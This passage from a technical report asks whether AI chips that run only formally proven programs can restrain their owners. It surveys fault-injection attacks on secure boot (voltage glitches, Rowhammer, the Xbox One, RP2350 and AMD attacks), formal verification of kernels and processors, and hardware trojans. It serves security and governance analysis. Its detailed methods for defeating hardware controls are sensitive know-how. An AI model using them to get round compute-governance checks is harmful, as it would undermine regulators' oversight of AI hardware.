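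Checkm8 has limits that help protect a phone's owner. The attacker needs physical access to the device, the effect disappears on restarting, and data protected by Apple's separate security processor stays locked without the owner's PIN or fingerprint. These limits do little for an AI chip that is meant to restrain its owner, because the owner already has the device, can repeat the attack at every start, and wants to run a program rather than read protected data.

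### How a fault gets past correct code

An attacker who cannot find a bug can create an error by disturbing the chip. Between two ticks of a processor's clock, signals pass through chains of logic gates and have to settle before the next tick, when registers store the results. This works only within a certain range of voltage, clock speed and temperature. There are four common ways to disturb it:

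- **Voltage.** A brief drop in the supply slows the gates, so some signals have not settled when the registers store them.
- **Clock.** An early tick has the same effect, because it gives the gates less time.
- **Electromagnetic pulse.** A small coil above the chip induces currents in one area of it.
- **Laser.** Light through the back of the silicon switches individual groups of transistors. The attacker has to open the package first.

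The result may be a flipped bit, a corrupted instruction or an instruction that has no effect at all. The last is especially useful against secure boot, because the whole procedure comes down to a decision like this one:

```
1   compare the computed hash with the stored hash
2   if they differ, go to 4
3   run the program
4   halt
```

If the processor skips line 2, it runs the program even if the hashes don't match. This code has no bug, and a proof that it never runs a program with the wrong hash would be valid. But the proof assumes that the processor carries out every instruction as specified, so it no longer applies after a fault.

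Induced faults can also defeat the check after start-up. In the array program of the previous section, a test at the top of the loop ends it when i reaches n. If a fault makes the processor skip that test once, when i = n, the program writes past the end of its array, even though the chip has checked a correct proof that it never does.

Software alone can induce some faults. Plundervolt, an attack published in 2019, used a feature of Intel processors that lets software lower the supply voltage to save power. A program with full control of the operating system lowered the voltage just enough to cause errors in calculations inside a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor. Intel responded by disabling the software control. Buhren and Krachenfels describe a later attack, VoltPillager, that produced the same effect on patched machines through wires attached to the connection between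 the processor and its voltage regulator.

Rowhammer exploits the main memory instead. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in densely packed rows, and if a program accesses one row rapidly enough, charge can leak in neighbouring rows until bits there flip. The program thereby changes memory that it has no permission to write. Because it can do this by only reading its own memory, it can satisfy a safety policy about memory access and have a valid proof. To exclude such a program, the policy would have to limit how often a program may access each row, or the memory would have to prevent the leakage.

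### What happened to consoles and microcontrollers

Console makers control which software runs because they earn money from games, and many of their customers have the skill and free time to attack those controls. The Reset Glitch Hack of 2011 defeated the controls on the Xbox 360. Hobbyists slowed the processor and sent a pulse along its reset line while it compared two hashes. The pulse was too short to restart the processor properly, but it could make different hashes appear equal. When an attempt failed, a small add-on board restarted the console and tried again.

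Microsoft protected its next console, the Xbox One of 2013, much more strongly, and nobody broke its ROM for about twelve years. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* lists the defences: two different signatures on the code, a memory protection unit, error-correcting codes on instructions, no working debug connections, and random delays to disrupt an attacker's timing. The ROM held only about 19 kilobytes of executable code, which Microsoft had reviewed heavily.

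In 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack on the Xbox One that uses two voltage faults in a single start-up. One makes the processor skip the loop that sets up memory protection. The other disturbs the copying of data from flash memory, so that the processor jumps to instructions Gaasedelen has supplied. Each fault works about 1% of the time, so both work in about one start in 10,000. Finding the right timing took campaigns of roughly 100,000 to several million restarts. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the attack gives control at every level, including the operating system, and that no software update can fix it.

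Appel and colleagues' proof checker compiles to about 3,900 instructions, or some 16 kilobytes, close to the size of the Xbox One's start-up code. Their approach recommends a small, carefully reviewed program in ROM. On the Xbox One, such a program seems to have worked well against software bugs, since Gaasedelen had to resort to faults, but its small size did not protect it from those faults.

A gate that lasted twelve years, as the Xbox One's did, could be enough to protect an AI chip for its useful life. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for the most advanced work 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor is launched. But Gaasedelen was one researcher attacking an old games console. A government that wanted to use ten thousand restricted AI chips could put a large laboratory to work on them immediately.

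Attackers broke the RP2350's protections within months of its release. Raspberry Pi released the chip in August 2024 with several features designed to resist faults, and offered $10,000 to anyone who could extract a secret from a locked one. When nobody succeeded in the first month, Raspberry Pi doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year, by which time it had four valid entries. Hextree, a security firm that Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes all five.

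Two of these attacks show how faults can get past the countermeasures. Marius Muench of the University of Birmingham made the chip skip one instruction during a restart, which sent it to unsigned code at an address he had chosen. The designers had hardened the code that received the restart command, but the function that carried it out relied on its inputs already being safe. Aedan Cullen attacked the chip as it read its security settings from one-time-programmable memory. To detect power failures, the chip also reads a known value at nearly the same time. Cullen cut the power just after the chip had read that value, which made the memory return it again in place of the real settings. The chip treated the value as settings, and it happened to switch debugging back on.

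Raspberry Pi acknowledged that it had overestimated how well its glitch detectors work, how hard it is to inject several faults in a row, and how much a laser attack costs. About a year after the chip's launch, it released a corrected version, described in *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*. This version fixes the flaws in the start-up code and in the reading of security settings, but not a fifth weakness, which lets a laboratory partly read the stored bits with an ion beam. By then the company had sold more than half a million boards with the chip, and those already in use keep their original ROM.

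Redesigning a chip after an attack does not always make it secure. Espressif, a maker of cheap wireless chips, released the ESP32 V3 because earlier versions were vulnerable to induced faults. Delvaux, Mune and colleagues (2024) bypassed all of the V3's security features, including secure boot, with a single electromagnetic pulse.

### AMD's secure processor and the arithmetic of repeated tries

All these devices are consumer products or very cheap, so their failures might be weak evidence about data-centre hardware. The AMD attack is better evidence. Buhren and Krachenfels wanted to defeat Secure Encrypted Virtualization, which is supposed to protect a cloud customer's data even from the cloud company's administrators. They attacked step 2 of the start-up sequence, where the ROM code checks the hash of the public key. They replaced the key in flash memory with their own and briefly lowered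 the voltage during this check. When this worked, the chip accepted their key and then correctly verified software they had signed with it.

The attacker needs physical access to the server, has to solder wires to its circuit board and must be able to restart it repeatedly, but doesn't need a software bug or any knowledge of the ROM's contents. The controller that times the voltage drop costs about $30 and fits inside a standard server case. Buhren and Krachenfels ran their own code on one processor from each of the three generations that supported the technology at the time. They could also extract the keys the chips use for attestation.

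| Processor generation | Successes in final series | Tries in final series | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen 1 | 36 | 18,309 | 0.197% |
| Zen 2 | 6 | 3,467 | 0.173% |
| Zen 3 | 6 | 4,653 | 0.129% |

These rates were measured after tuning the timing and depth of the voltage drop, since the best settings differ between processors. On each processor, the search for these settings produced a first success in less than six hours.

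A success rate of a fifth of one per cent sounds reassuring until one considers how often the attacker can try. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 0.1% and N = 5,000, this is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Each try on the AMD chips took 3.14 seconds, mostly because the circuit board could not restart any faster. The next table applies the formula at that speed.

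| Chance per try | Tries for a 50% chance | Time | Tries for a 99.3% chance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 36 minutes | 5,000 | 4.4 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 | 6 hours | 50,000 | 44 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 693,000 | 25 days | 5,000,000 | 6 months |

The formula is only approximate for a real chip. Buhren and Krachenfels report average waits of 13.5 to 46.5 minutes, but warn that the successes were unevenly spread over time, so nobody can calculate a reliable worst case from the rates.

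For a rule about AI, the cost of attacking many chips matters more. Buhren and Krachenfels prepared their Zen 3 system in under four hours. At four hours each, 10,000 chips would take 40,000 hours, or about twenty people working for a year, and much of the tuning runs unattended. The fault has to succeed again at every restart, but the controller stays in the server and repeats the attack automatically. The delay matters little if the server restarts only once a month. This would be a large and conspicuous operation for a criminal group, but a modest expense for a state or for a company that had already paid for 10,000 AI processors.

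Petrie and Aarne treat a voltage glitch during the signature check as the most common physical attack on secure boot, and warn that it can work on AI chips that lack protection against it. An on-chip proof checker would have the same weakness. Checking a long proof may take millions of instructions, but it ends in a single decision to accept or reject, and an attacker only has to disrupt that decision.

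### Defences and the limits they assume

Sensors are the most direct defence. A detector halts the chip if the supply voltage dips. Hextree found that the RP2350's detectors, at their highest sensitivity, caught many voltage glitches but missed enough to make an attack feasible. Muench and colleagues explain two of the reasons in their conference slides. The designers had calibrated the detectors for the chip's normal clock speed, but the code under attack ran on a slower clock. The detectors also measure at particular places on the chip, and an electromagnetic pulse can cause a fault elsewhere.

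Buhren and Krachenfels think well of an Nvidia patent in which parts of a chip with separate power supplies monitor each other, though they expect it would miss some glitches. They are more doubtful about encrypting the commands to the voltage regulator, because an attacker can replace the regulator. Moving the regulator inside the chip would not stop electromagnetic attacks.

Programmers can also write code so that one fault does not defeat the check. They can represent "accept" and "reject" by long numbers that differ in many bits, test each condition twice, and keep a running count to detect skipped steps. If an attacker must cause two independent faults, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, both succeed once in a million tries, and the attacker needs 25 days instead of 36 minutes for an even chance of success. As the Xbox One shows, this estimate is optimistic, because an attacker who can tune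 each fault separately may raise both rates to 1%, for a combined chance of 1 in 10,000.

Limiting the number of tries looks more powerful in theory. If a chip permanently disabled itself after ten failures, an attacker with a p = 0.1% chance of success per try would succeed on about 1% of chips. With 10,000 chips, they would get roughly 100 that run any code, and the other 9,900 would be disabled, which would be a ruinously expensive way to build a computing cluster. The limit would also make the attack much harder to tune, since the attacker would have to destroy a great many chips to learn the right timing, which varies from chip to chip.

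If a normal start resets the counter, the attacker can make nine attempts, start the chip once with genuine firmware, and make nine more. If nothing ever resets it, power cuts and faulty updates will gradually use up an honest owner's allowed failures. Petrie and Aarne list a low rate of false alarms among the requirements for any such system, because a company will not accept hardware that could destroy itself after a thunderstorm. A compulsory one-hour wait after every failure would be less drastic, and 5,000 tries would still take about seven months. However, the chip would have to keep track of the time while switched off, and the attacker might aim a fault at the instruction that records the failure.

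None of these measures comes with a proof. Proving that a defence works requires first stating which faults are possible, and Buhren and Krachenfels say that "there is no model which covers all possible faults". Researchers can prove only that a design survives every fault of a specified kind.

Suppose the attacker can make the processor skip one instruction. The instruction i := i + 1 is vulnerable, and simply repeating it would add 2. But a compiler can replace it with four instructions that use a spare register t:

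```
1   t := i + 1
2   t := i + 1
3   i := t
4   i := t
```

If the processor skips any one of these four instructions, the other copy does the same work and i still goes up by exactly 1, which can be proved by checking each case. Researchers have verified replacements of this type for most of a real processor's instructions. They make the program at least twice as long, and the guarantee covers only one skip in each short sequence. It fails if the attacker causes two skips in a row, or changes a value instead of skipping an instruction.

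If two processors run the same program in step, a circuit that compares their results can detect any fault that affects only one of them. The designer assumes that an attacker cannot cause the same error in both at once, and that the comparing circuit works. The first assumption may not hold if the processors share a power supply, because a voltage drop can affect both.

The theoretical paper *Private Circuits II* (Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2006) gives a general method for converting a circuit into a larger one that erases its memory when it detects serious tampering. No part of the circuit has to be out of the attacker's reach. The attacker may keep altering wires indefinitely, but only a limited number in each clock cycle. A laser aimed at one spot may stay within that limit, but a drop in the supply voltage slows every gate on the line and can disturb many wires at once, possibly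 more than the limit the designer chose. The theorem also concerns the secrecy of what the circuit stores, whereas a chip that must refuse unproven programs needs to make correct decisions.

Buhren and Krachenfels propose that the chip derive its secrets from a hash of whatever software it has loaded. An attacker who forces the chip to run other code then gets only the secrets that belong to that code, which nobody else accepts. This would protect keys well, but a GPU can multiply matrices without any secret. Designers would have to make something the owner wants depend on the right keys. This could be the connections between chips, because training a large model takes thousands of them working together. The owner of many subverted chips could still try to connect them to one another.

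## What has been proved about processors and their core software

A mistake in a processor's design can make a formally proven program misbehave, even if nobody tampers with the processor. Researchers have therefore extended proofs from programs down to operating systems and circuits. They have succeeded with small systems, but nobody has published a comparable proof for a data-centre GPU.

### The layers between a program and the silicon

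A complete proof for a chip that runs only proven code would have to cover six layers:

1. The program obeys the safety policy.
2. The compiler produces machine code that does what the source code means. Proof-carrying code avoids this layer.
3. The operating system keeps programs apart and protects its own memory.
4. The instruction set, the processor's contract with programmers, gives the operating system the protection it relies on.
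5. The circuit description, which engineers write in a language such as Verilog, implements that instruction set.
6. The physical layout of transistors and wires implements the circuit description.

Researchers usually connect two layers with a refinement proof. The lower layer refines the upper one if the upper one allows everything the lower one can do. To prove this, researchers define which states of the two layers match, then show that, from matching states, every step of the lower layer has a counterpart in the upper layer that leads to matching states again. If the circuit refines the instruction set and the instruction set refines the specification, the circuit refines the specification.

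The two proofs connect only if they use exactly the same description of the layer between them. In 2024, researchers at the CISPA research centre in Germany disclosed GhostWrite, a flaw in a processor by the Chinese company T-Head. Some of its vector instructions wrote straight to physical memory, bypassing the address translation that keeps programs apart. A program could respect its memory bounds according to the official instruction set and still overwrite the operating system. The only remedy was to switch off the vector instructions. When the proofs connect, an error like this one would make the circuit's proof fail, so people no longer need to trust the description in the middle.

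### seL4, a proven kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel that handles little more than memory, scheduling and messages, and leaves device drivers to ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported what they believe was the first proof that the code of a complete, general-purpose kernel follows its specification. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code.

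The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each system call does. The executable specification, translated from a prototype in the language Haskell, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third description is the C code. The proof allows user programs to do anything to the memory they control, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. It implies that the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and that no user program can subvert it with a buffer overflow.

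Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and libraries. The proof is 200,000 lines long. Klein and colleagues estimated that they could verify a similar kernel in 6 person-years. Before verification began in earnest, other people using the kernel had found 16 defects in the C code, and verification revealed another 144.

Proving the kernel correct seems to have slowed it only a little. Sending a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly code in a related kernel, but the proof did not yet cover the optimised C code that achieved the 224-cycle result.

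Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* notes that the group has since extended the proofs to the compiled binary, to high-level security properties and to more types of processor. Some assumptions remain, and the project lists them in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors) and 1,200 lines of boot code are correct.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address-translation tables correctly.
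- Devices that access memory directly, without going through the processor, are absent or behave properly.
- The hardware matches the formal model, stays within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every channel through which they could. The project knows this to be false, since the proof leaves out timing.

These assumptions are reasonable for a drone or a server in a locked room, but an owner who attacks their own chip violates the assumption about tampering. The assumption about devices would also be hard to meet on a GPU, which has dedicated circuits for copying data in and out of memory.

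### Komodo, a proven enclave monitor

Giving hardware less to do can reduce the assumptions made about it. Intel's SGX, a set of instructions for creating secure enclaves, gives the hardware more to do. *Komodo* (Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues, 2017) criticizes SGX for putting a mechanism almost as complex as a microkernel into silicon and microcode, where outsiders cannot inspect it and Intel can change it only slowly. Intel had published proofs about formal models of SGX, but the paper reports no apparent formal link between those models and the real implementation.

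Komodo needs only isolated memory, protected modes of execution, a root of trust for attestation and a source of random numbers from the hardware. A small monitor written in verified assembly code provides the remaining functions. The security proof covers an attacker who controls the operating system and one enclave. It shows that if two situations look identical to this attacker but differ in another enclave's secrets, they still look identical after any call to the monitor, apart from a few things that an enclave may reveal, such as its return value. Reid, in *Komodo*, notes a later argument that this property is more accurately called non-leakage.

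The work in *Disentangle Secure-Enclave Hardware from Software* took two person-years, according to slides by Ferraiuolo. The proof has 18,655 lines for 2,710 lines of implementation. Entering and leaving an enclave took 738 cycles, compared with about 7,100 on SGX. The comparison is inexact because the processors differ and SGX also encrypts memory, but verified software evidently does not have to be slow.

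The group's earlier, unverified version had only about 950 lines but still contained critical security bugs. One call took two memory pages and checked that both were free, but not that they were different. A short, carefully reviewed program in ROM, such as the Xbox One's, could easily contain a similar mistake.

Komodo is still a research prototype. Its monitor and enclaves run on a single processor core, and it offers no practical security because the Raspberry Pi used for the prototype cannot isolate the monitor's memory. The public code repository, Microsoft's *Project Komodo*, is now read-only and has no maintainer.

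### CHERI, a proven instruction set

The proofs of seL4 and Komodo both assume that a description of the instruction set is accurate. CHERI, a project of the University of Cambridge and SRI International, adds protection to the instruction set itself. An ordinary pointer is a number, so a program can create one for any address. CHERI replaces it with a capability, which holds an address together with the bounds and permissions for its use. A hidden tag bit marks the capability as genuine. A program can narrow a capability's bounds and permissions but never widen them, and overwriting a capability with ordinary data clears the tag.

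If the array program from earlier in this report received a capability for its n cells, the processor would stop it from writing to cell n, even without a proof from the supplier. This guarantee holds only if none of the processor's hundreds of instructions lets a program forge or widen a capability.

A team has proved a security theorem about Morello, Arm's prototype CHERI processor, and explains the proof on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge's security researchers. The theorem is roughly that, whatever code runs, the set of capabilities it can reach does not grow until control passes to another security domain in a permitted way. The team proved that any capability an instruction writes to a register derives legally from those it started with, and that a capability authorises every memory access. Applying these two facts to each instruction in turn proves the theorem for whole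 programs.

Arm's specification of Morello has 62,000 lines, which became 210,000 lines in the proof system Isabelle. The team spent 23 person-months on models and tools, then about 24 on the proof. Testing took another 17. The team kept up with weekly changes to the design. It found three errors that would have violated the theorem, and Arm corrected them before manufacturing the chip.

The proof assumes that no external debugger is active. This matters because Cullen's attack on the RP2350 worked by switching debugging back on. The proof also covers only one processor core at a time, and only the instruction set. The team called proving that Morello's circuits implement that instruction set "beyond the current state of the art".

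Progress since then has been on smaller processors. In 2025 Louis-Emile Ploix, Tom Melham and others verified the circuit description of CHERIoT-Ibex, a small CHERI processor for embedded devices. They showed that it exchanges the same data with memory that a slightly modified version of the official instruction-set specification prescribes.

### XOM, where an exhaustive search found an attack

The proofs about seL4 and CHERI do not cover an attacker who alters the memory chips. Lie, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) considered such an attacker in *Specifying and Verifying Hardware for Tamper-Resistant Software*, an older study of XOM. XOM is a processor architecture from Stanford University that encrypts a program's data whenever it leaves the processor, and trusts neither the operating system nor external memory. The study used a model checker, a tool that tries every possible sequence of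 actions in a small model of a system.

The XOM hardware was checked by running two models side by side. One contained the hardware and an adversary, and the other was an ideal machine with no adversary. If the user's registers ever differed between the two, the adversary had tampered with the program undetected.

The model checker found a replay attack, in which the attacker makes the processor accept old data as current. The processor keeps a hash of the memory's contents to detect changes. Because hashing is slow, Lie and colleagues had tried updating the hash only when data moved from the processor's cache to memory. If a program has stored the value A in memory and then writes B, which is still only in the cache, a hostile operating system can discard B. The program's next read returns A, and the hash matches because the processor never updated it for B.

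Other researchers had already suspected that such an attack was possible. A faster way of updating the hash also failed, because it removed the old value from the hash without checking it first. The successful version updates the hash at every write to the cache and checks memory before each update. This is slow because each check reads the whole protected region.

Their model had just three registers, three cache locations and three memory locations, and the search took four to six hours. They argued that a model this small could represent every attack their adversary could make, but did not prove it. Enlarging such a model quickly becomes impractical, since each additional bit can double the number of states.

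### From a specification to a circuit

Unlike the work above, *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) connects an application to a circuit, using a system called Knox. A hardware security module is a small device that holds a secret key and uses it on request, for instance to sign certificates.

This definition of security compares the real device with an imaginary one, in which an emulator must produce the same signals on the output wires at every clock cycle. The emulator doesn't know the secret and can only send requests to the specification. If it can still match the real device perfectly, the real device's wires reveal nothing beyond what the specification allows. The definition therefore covers leaks through timing as well as wrong answers.

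Knox compared the circuit with the specification directly, which was too difficult for software that performs public-key cryptography. Its successor, Parfait, divides the comparison into steps. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) connects five descriptions of a signing device: a specification of 40 lines, a program in a language designed for proofs, its translation into C, the assembly code, and the complete circuit with the program in its ROM. The software has 2,300 lines and the circuit description has 13,500, most of which describe Ibex, an open-source processor.

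Checking the circuit took 80 hours of computing. When the team replaced Ibex with another small processor, adapting the proof took two hours of work and ten new lines. The device makes 1.1 signatures a second, whereas the same program makes 8.1 when compiled with an ordinary optimising compiler, and two commercial devices make 12.5 and 13.7. The device is slower mainly because its program is compiled with CompCert, which comes with a proof of correctness but produces slower code.

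The proof ends at the circuit description and excludes physical attacks. Athalye and colleagues also had to replace Ibex's multiplier and simplify how the processor resets. They expect processors that execute instructions out of order, such as fast Intel and AMD ones, to need new techniques.

Parfait also proves that one program runs correctly on one processor, but a chip that accepts programs from outsiders needs a theorem about all programs. In 2021, Andres Erbsen and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proved such a theorem for a simple processor and connected it to the software of a device that switches a light on and off.

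Parfait's approach suits the gate better than it suits the GPU, because the proof checker is a single fixed program that could run on a small processor of its own. But the checker by Appel and colleagues needed 9.4 seconds at 1 GHz for its test proof, or about 9.4 billion cycles. Parfait's tool analyses about 304 cycles a second on Ibex, so analysing a run of that length would take almost a year. A proof of the checker would probably have to use loop invariants instead of stepping through each loop.

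### What these proofs cost and where they failed

| System | What researchers proved | Size of the system or specification | Lines of proof | Effort on the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The C code follows its specification | 7,500 lines of C | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| Morello | Programs cannot forge capabilities | 62,000 lines of specification | 54,500, of which a tool generated 37,000 | 24 person-months |
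| Komodo | The monitor is correct and protects enclaves | 2,710 lines | 18,655 | 2 person-years for the whole system |

The seL4 row counts only the C code that Trustworthy Systems lists as verified in 2009. The rows are not a ranking. The microkerneldude blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* criticises papers that compare verified systems by their ratio of proof to code, which is misleading. Morello's theorem, for example, covers a much larger object than seL4's but establishes much less about it.

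Most errors found in systems after they were verified have been in the specifications and assumptions. Jeehoon Kang and others found two bugs in CompCert, one allowed by an incomplete specification and the other caused by a false axiom. When Ferraiuolo and colleagues ran Komodo, every bug they found was in a trusted or incompletely specified part. For instance, the program that printed the verified instructions as text printed some of them wrongly. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and others found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems and traced them to false assumptions about the unverified parts.

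The proven parts have been much more reliable. The seL4 project cites a study in which researchers tested compilers with random programs. In about six years of processor time on CompCert, they found no program that its 2011 development version miscompiled, but they found miscompilations in every other compiler they tested.

The most serious failure of an assumption behind seL4's proof was Meltdown, a hardware flaw published in 2018 that let programs read the kernel's memory on many Intel processors. The seL4 developers had to add a workaround, although their proof about the kernel's code was still valid.

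### What chip makers prove and what they simulate

In 1994 Intel's Pentium was found to divide some numbers wrongly, and replacing the chips cost the company $475 million. After that, Intel and AMD began using formal methods to prove their arithmetic circuits correct. For the Core i7 of 2008, Intel used proof as the main check on the part of the core that executes instructions, and stopped measuring test coverage there. Roope Kaivola and others at Intel estimated the effort at about 20 person-years, similar to seL4's proof.

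Makers also use formal tools on the protocols that keep caches consistent, and routinely use software to check that the logic gates match the circuit description. Arm compares its processors with its instruction-set specification, but mostly over short sequences of instructions, which helps find bugs but does not prove there are none. Makers check the behaviour of the whole chip with simulation and with emulators that run the design before manufacture. Simulation and emulation exercise only a tiny fraction of the possible states. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group, 14% of chip projects produced a first version that needed no correction.

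Nvidia publishes little about how it verifies its GPU designs. It writes some security firmware in SPARK, a programming language that supports proofs, and in 2019 its researchers published a formal model of how one GPU thread's writes to memory become visible to other threads. Neither is a proof that the GPU's circuits are correct.

### Whether the proofs can scale to a GPU

Nvidia's B200 GPU has 208 billion transistors, perhaps a million times as many as an Ibex core. Verifying it would be less difficult than that ratio implies, because a GPU consists largely of copies of the same units, and one proof can cover all the copies. The connections between the units are harder to verify. seL4's 2009 proof and the proofs for Komodo and Morello each cover a single core, while a data-centre GPU keeps more than 100,000 threads in progress at once. Researchers at Yale have proved a multicore kernel,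 CertiKOS, correct, but on a far smaller scale.

The effort needed to verify a design depends mainly on how much its parts affect one another. Suppose, for illustration, that a GPU's circuit description had a million lines and each line took as much work to verify as a line of a second seL4. At 6 person-years for 7,500 lines, the proof would take 800 person-years, which a large chip maker could afford. However, Klein and colleagues had to show that every operation in the kernel preserves more than 150 invariants. If the numbers of operations and invariants both grew in proportion to the size of the design, the effort would grow with the square of its size, to over 100,000 person-years. Designers can stay nearer the lower figure by dividing the chip into modules that affect each other only in a few specified ways.

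A proof could also cover less than full correctness. A GPU can multiply incorrectly without running an unproven program. The gate needs narrower properties, for example that no instruction executes unless the checker has approved it. The Morello proof shows that researchers can establish one such property for a very large specification. A similar proof for a GPU would still have to cover every circuit that can write to program memory, such as the copying engines and the debugging port. It would satisfy Tegmark and Omohundro's stricter definition only if the GPU's specification contained nothing but those narrower properties.

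AI could reduce the cost of either approach, but there is less evidence for hardware than for software. In 2025 Nvidia researchers published CVDP, a set of 783 chip-design and verification problems. The best models they tested solved no more than 34% of the code-generation problems at the first attempt, and did especially badly on agentic tasks involving verification. Models have improved a great deal since, so they would probably do better now. In early 2026 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, launched an AI agent that writes and debugs designs and tests, and claimed that it made engineers up to ten times as productive. That claim is about productivity, though, and better testing does not prove that a design is correct.

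AI seems most likely to help with finding invariants. Establishing them took 80% of the effort in the first stage of the seL4 proof, which connected the abstract specification to the executable one. Even if AI systems could connect every layer of a GPU with such proofs, people would still have to read the policy at the top and the model of the circuit at the bottom.

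## Whether the manufactured chip matches the proven design

A proof about a processor's circuits applies to the design file that a factory uses to make the chip. If somebody changes a gate between the file and the finished chip, the proof still holds for the file but may not hold for the chip. Engineers call a malicious change of this kind a hardware trojan. A trojan can consist of a single added gate, and the inspection methods most likely to find it also destroy the chip.

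### Where a change can enter

Between the circuit description and the customer, there are at least five points where somebody could alter a chip:

- Design tools translate the description into standard cells, which are ready-made circuits for simple functions such as AND or NOT, and then place and connect them. A subverted tool could add cells of its own.
- Designers buy some blocks, such as USB controllers, from other companies, and a supplier could hide something in one.
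- The designer sends the finished layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for others. The foundry turns it into masks, the stencils for each layer of the chip. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that one employee with access to the files could alter the layout without help.
- The foundry could change the manufacturing process itself, for instance the chemical treatment of certain transistors.
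- A packaging firm or courier could substitute a different chip.

Swapping one chip for another requires no skill in chip design. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, recalls opening microSD cards labelled with the same brand and capacity and finding very different chips inside. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an American intelligence document describing how the National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to customers, installed implants and sent it on.

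Proofs can cover the design tools and the bought-in blocks, because an independent program can compare the final layout with the proven description. They cannot cover the later stages, because a proof checker works on files and cannot inspect the silicon itself. A company that owned a factory would avoid some of the risk, but most designers use someone else's because of the cost. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) cites a forecast that equipping a factory for the smallest transistors would cost $20 billion by 2020.

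If the chip is meant to restrain its owner, a regulator would worry about a hidden way to switch off the proof check, and the owner would worry about a hidden way to spy on its work or shut down its data centre. Petrie and Aarne therefore want third parties to be able to verify that such hardware works as intended.

### Two trojans

Manufacturers make transistors by adding traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon. Becker (2013) presented a trojan that changes the type of dopant in existing transistors, which in effect fixes the inputs of some gates at 0 or 1. It adds no circuitry and leaves the wiring unchanged, so the chip looks right in a picture of its wiring layers. Threatpost's *Researchers develop undetectable hardware trojans* reports that Becker's team tried this on the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. If some of a generator's bits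 are fixed, anyone who knows about the change may be able to guess keys that look random to everyone else.

Yang and colleagues note that this method can only alter existing circuits, which makes an elaborate trigger hard to build, so ordinary testing is more likely to expose the trojan. Other researchers later detected such changes by stripping a chip down to the contacts of its transistors, at an estimated 16 times the cost of stopping at the wiring.

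Yang and colleagues built a hardware trojan called A2 that stays inactive until a program triggers it. They added a capacitor, which stores electric charge, to an open-source processor called the OR1200. Each time a certain wire changes value, a little charge flows into the capacitor and then leaks away. Ordinary programs change the wire too rarely to fill the capacitor. A program written to trigger the trojan changes the wire often enough to fill it, and the trojan then sets the bit that marks the running program as having the operating system's privileges.

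The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and none of five ordinary programs set it off. The trigger can be as small as one gate, while a version in normal digital logic took 91 cells. The small trigger delayed the wire's signal by about 1.2 picoseconds in a clock cycle of about 4,000 picoseconds, and its power use could not be distinguished from the processor's normal fluctuations.

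Like Rowhammer, A2 could get past a proof checker. The program that charges the capacitor needs no special privileges and doesn't have to touch forbidden memory, so it could probably carry a valid proof of memory safety.

*R2D2* (2018) describes a defence in which an extra circuit monitors chosen signals and interrupts the processor if they change abnormally often. The defence worked on a manufactured chip with an analogue trojan. But the designer has to guess which signals an attacker will use, and an untrusted foundry could alter the extra circuit too.

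Both trojans were research projects. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) states that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. Because trojans are so hard to find, the lack of reports is weak evidence that none existed.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well inspection works on real chips. Since they couldn't alter finished chips, one team changed ten cells in the layout of each of four chips, and another team looked for the differences without knowing where they were. The first team replaced some cells with filler, so that the chip had a working cell where the layout showed none, and replaced others with different cells.

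The searchers milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope, and used software to compare the cells with the layout. Generations of chip manufacturing processes are named in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean smaller features.

| Process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
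|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. It thinks a clean room, better microscopes and better algorithms could improve the results at 28 nm, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

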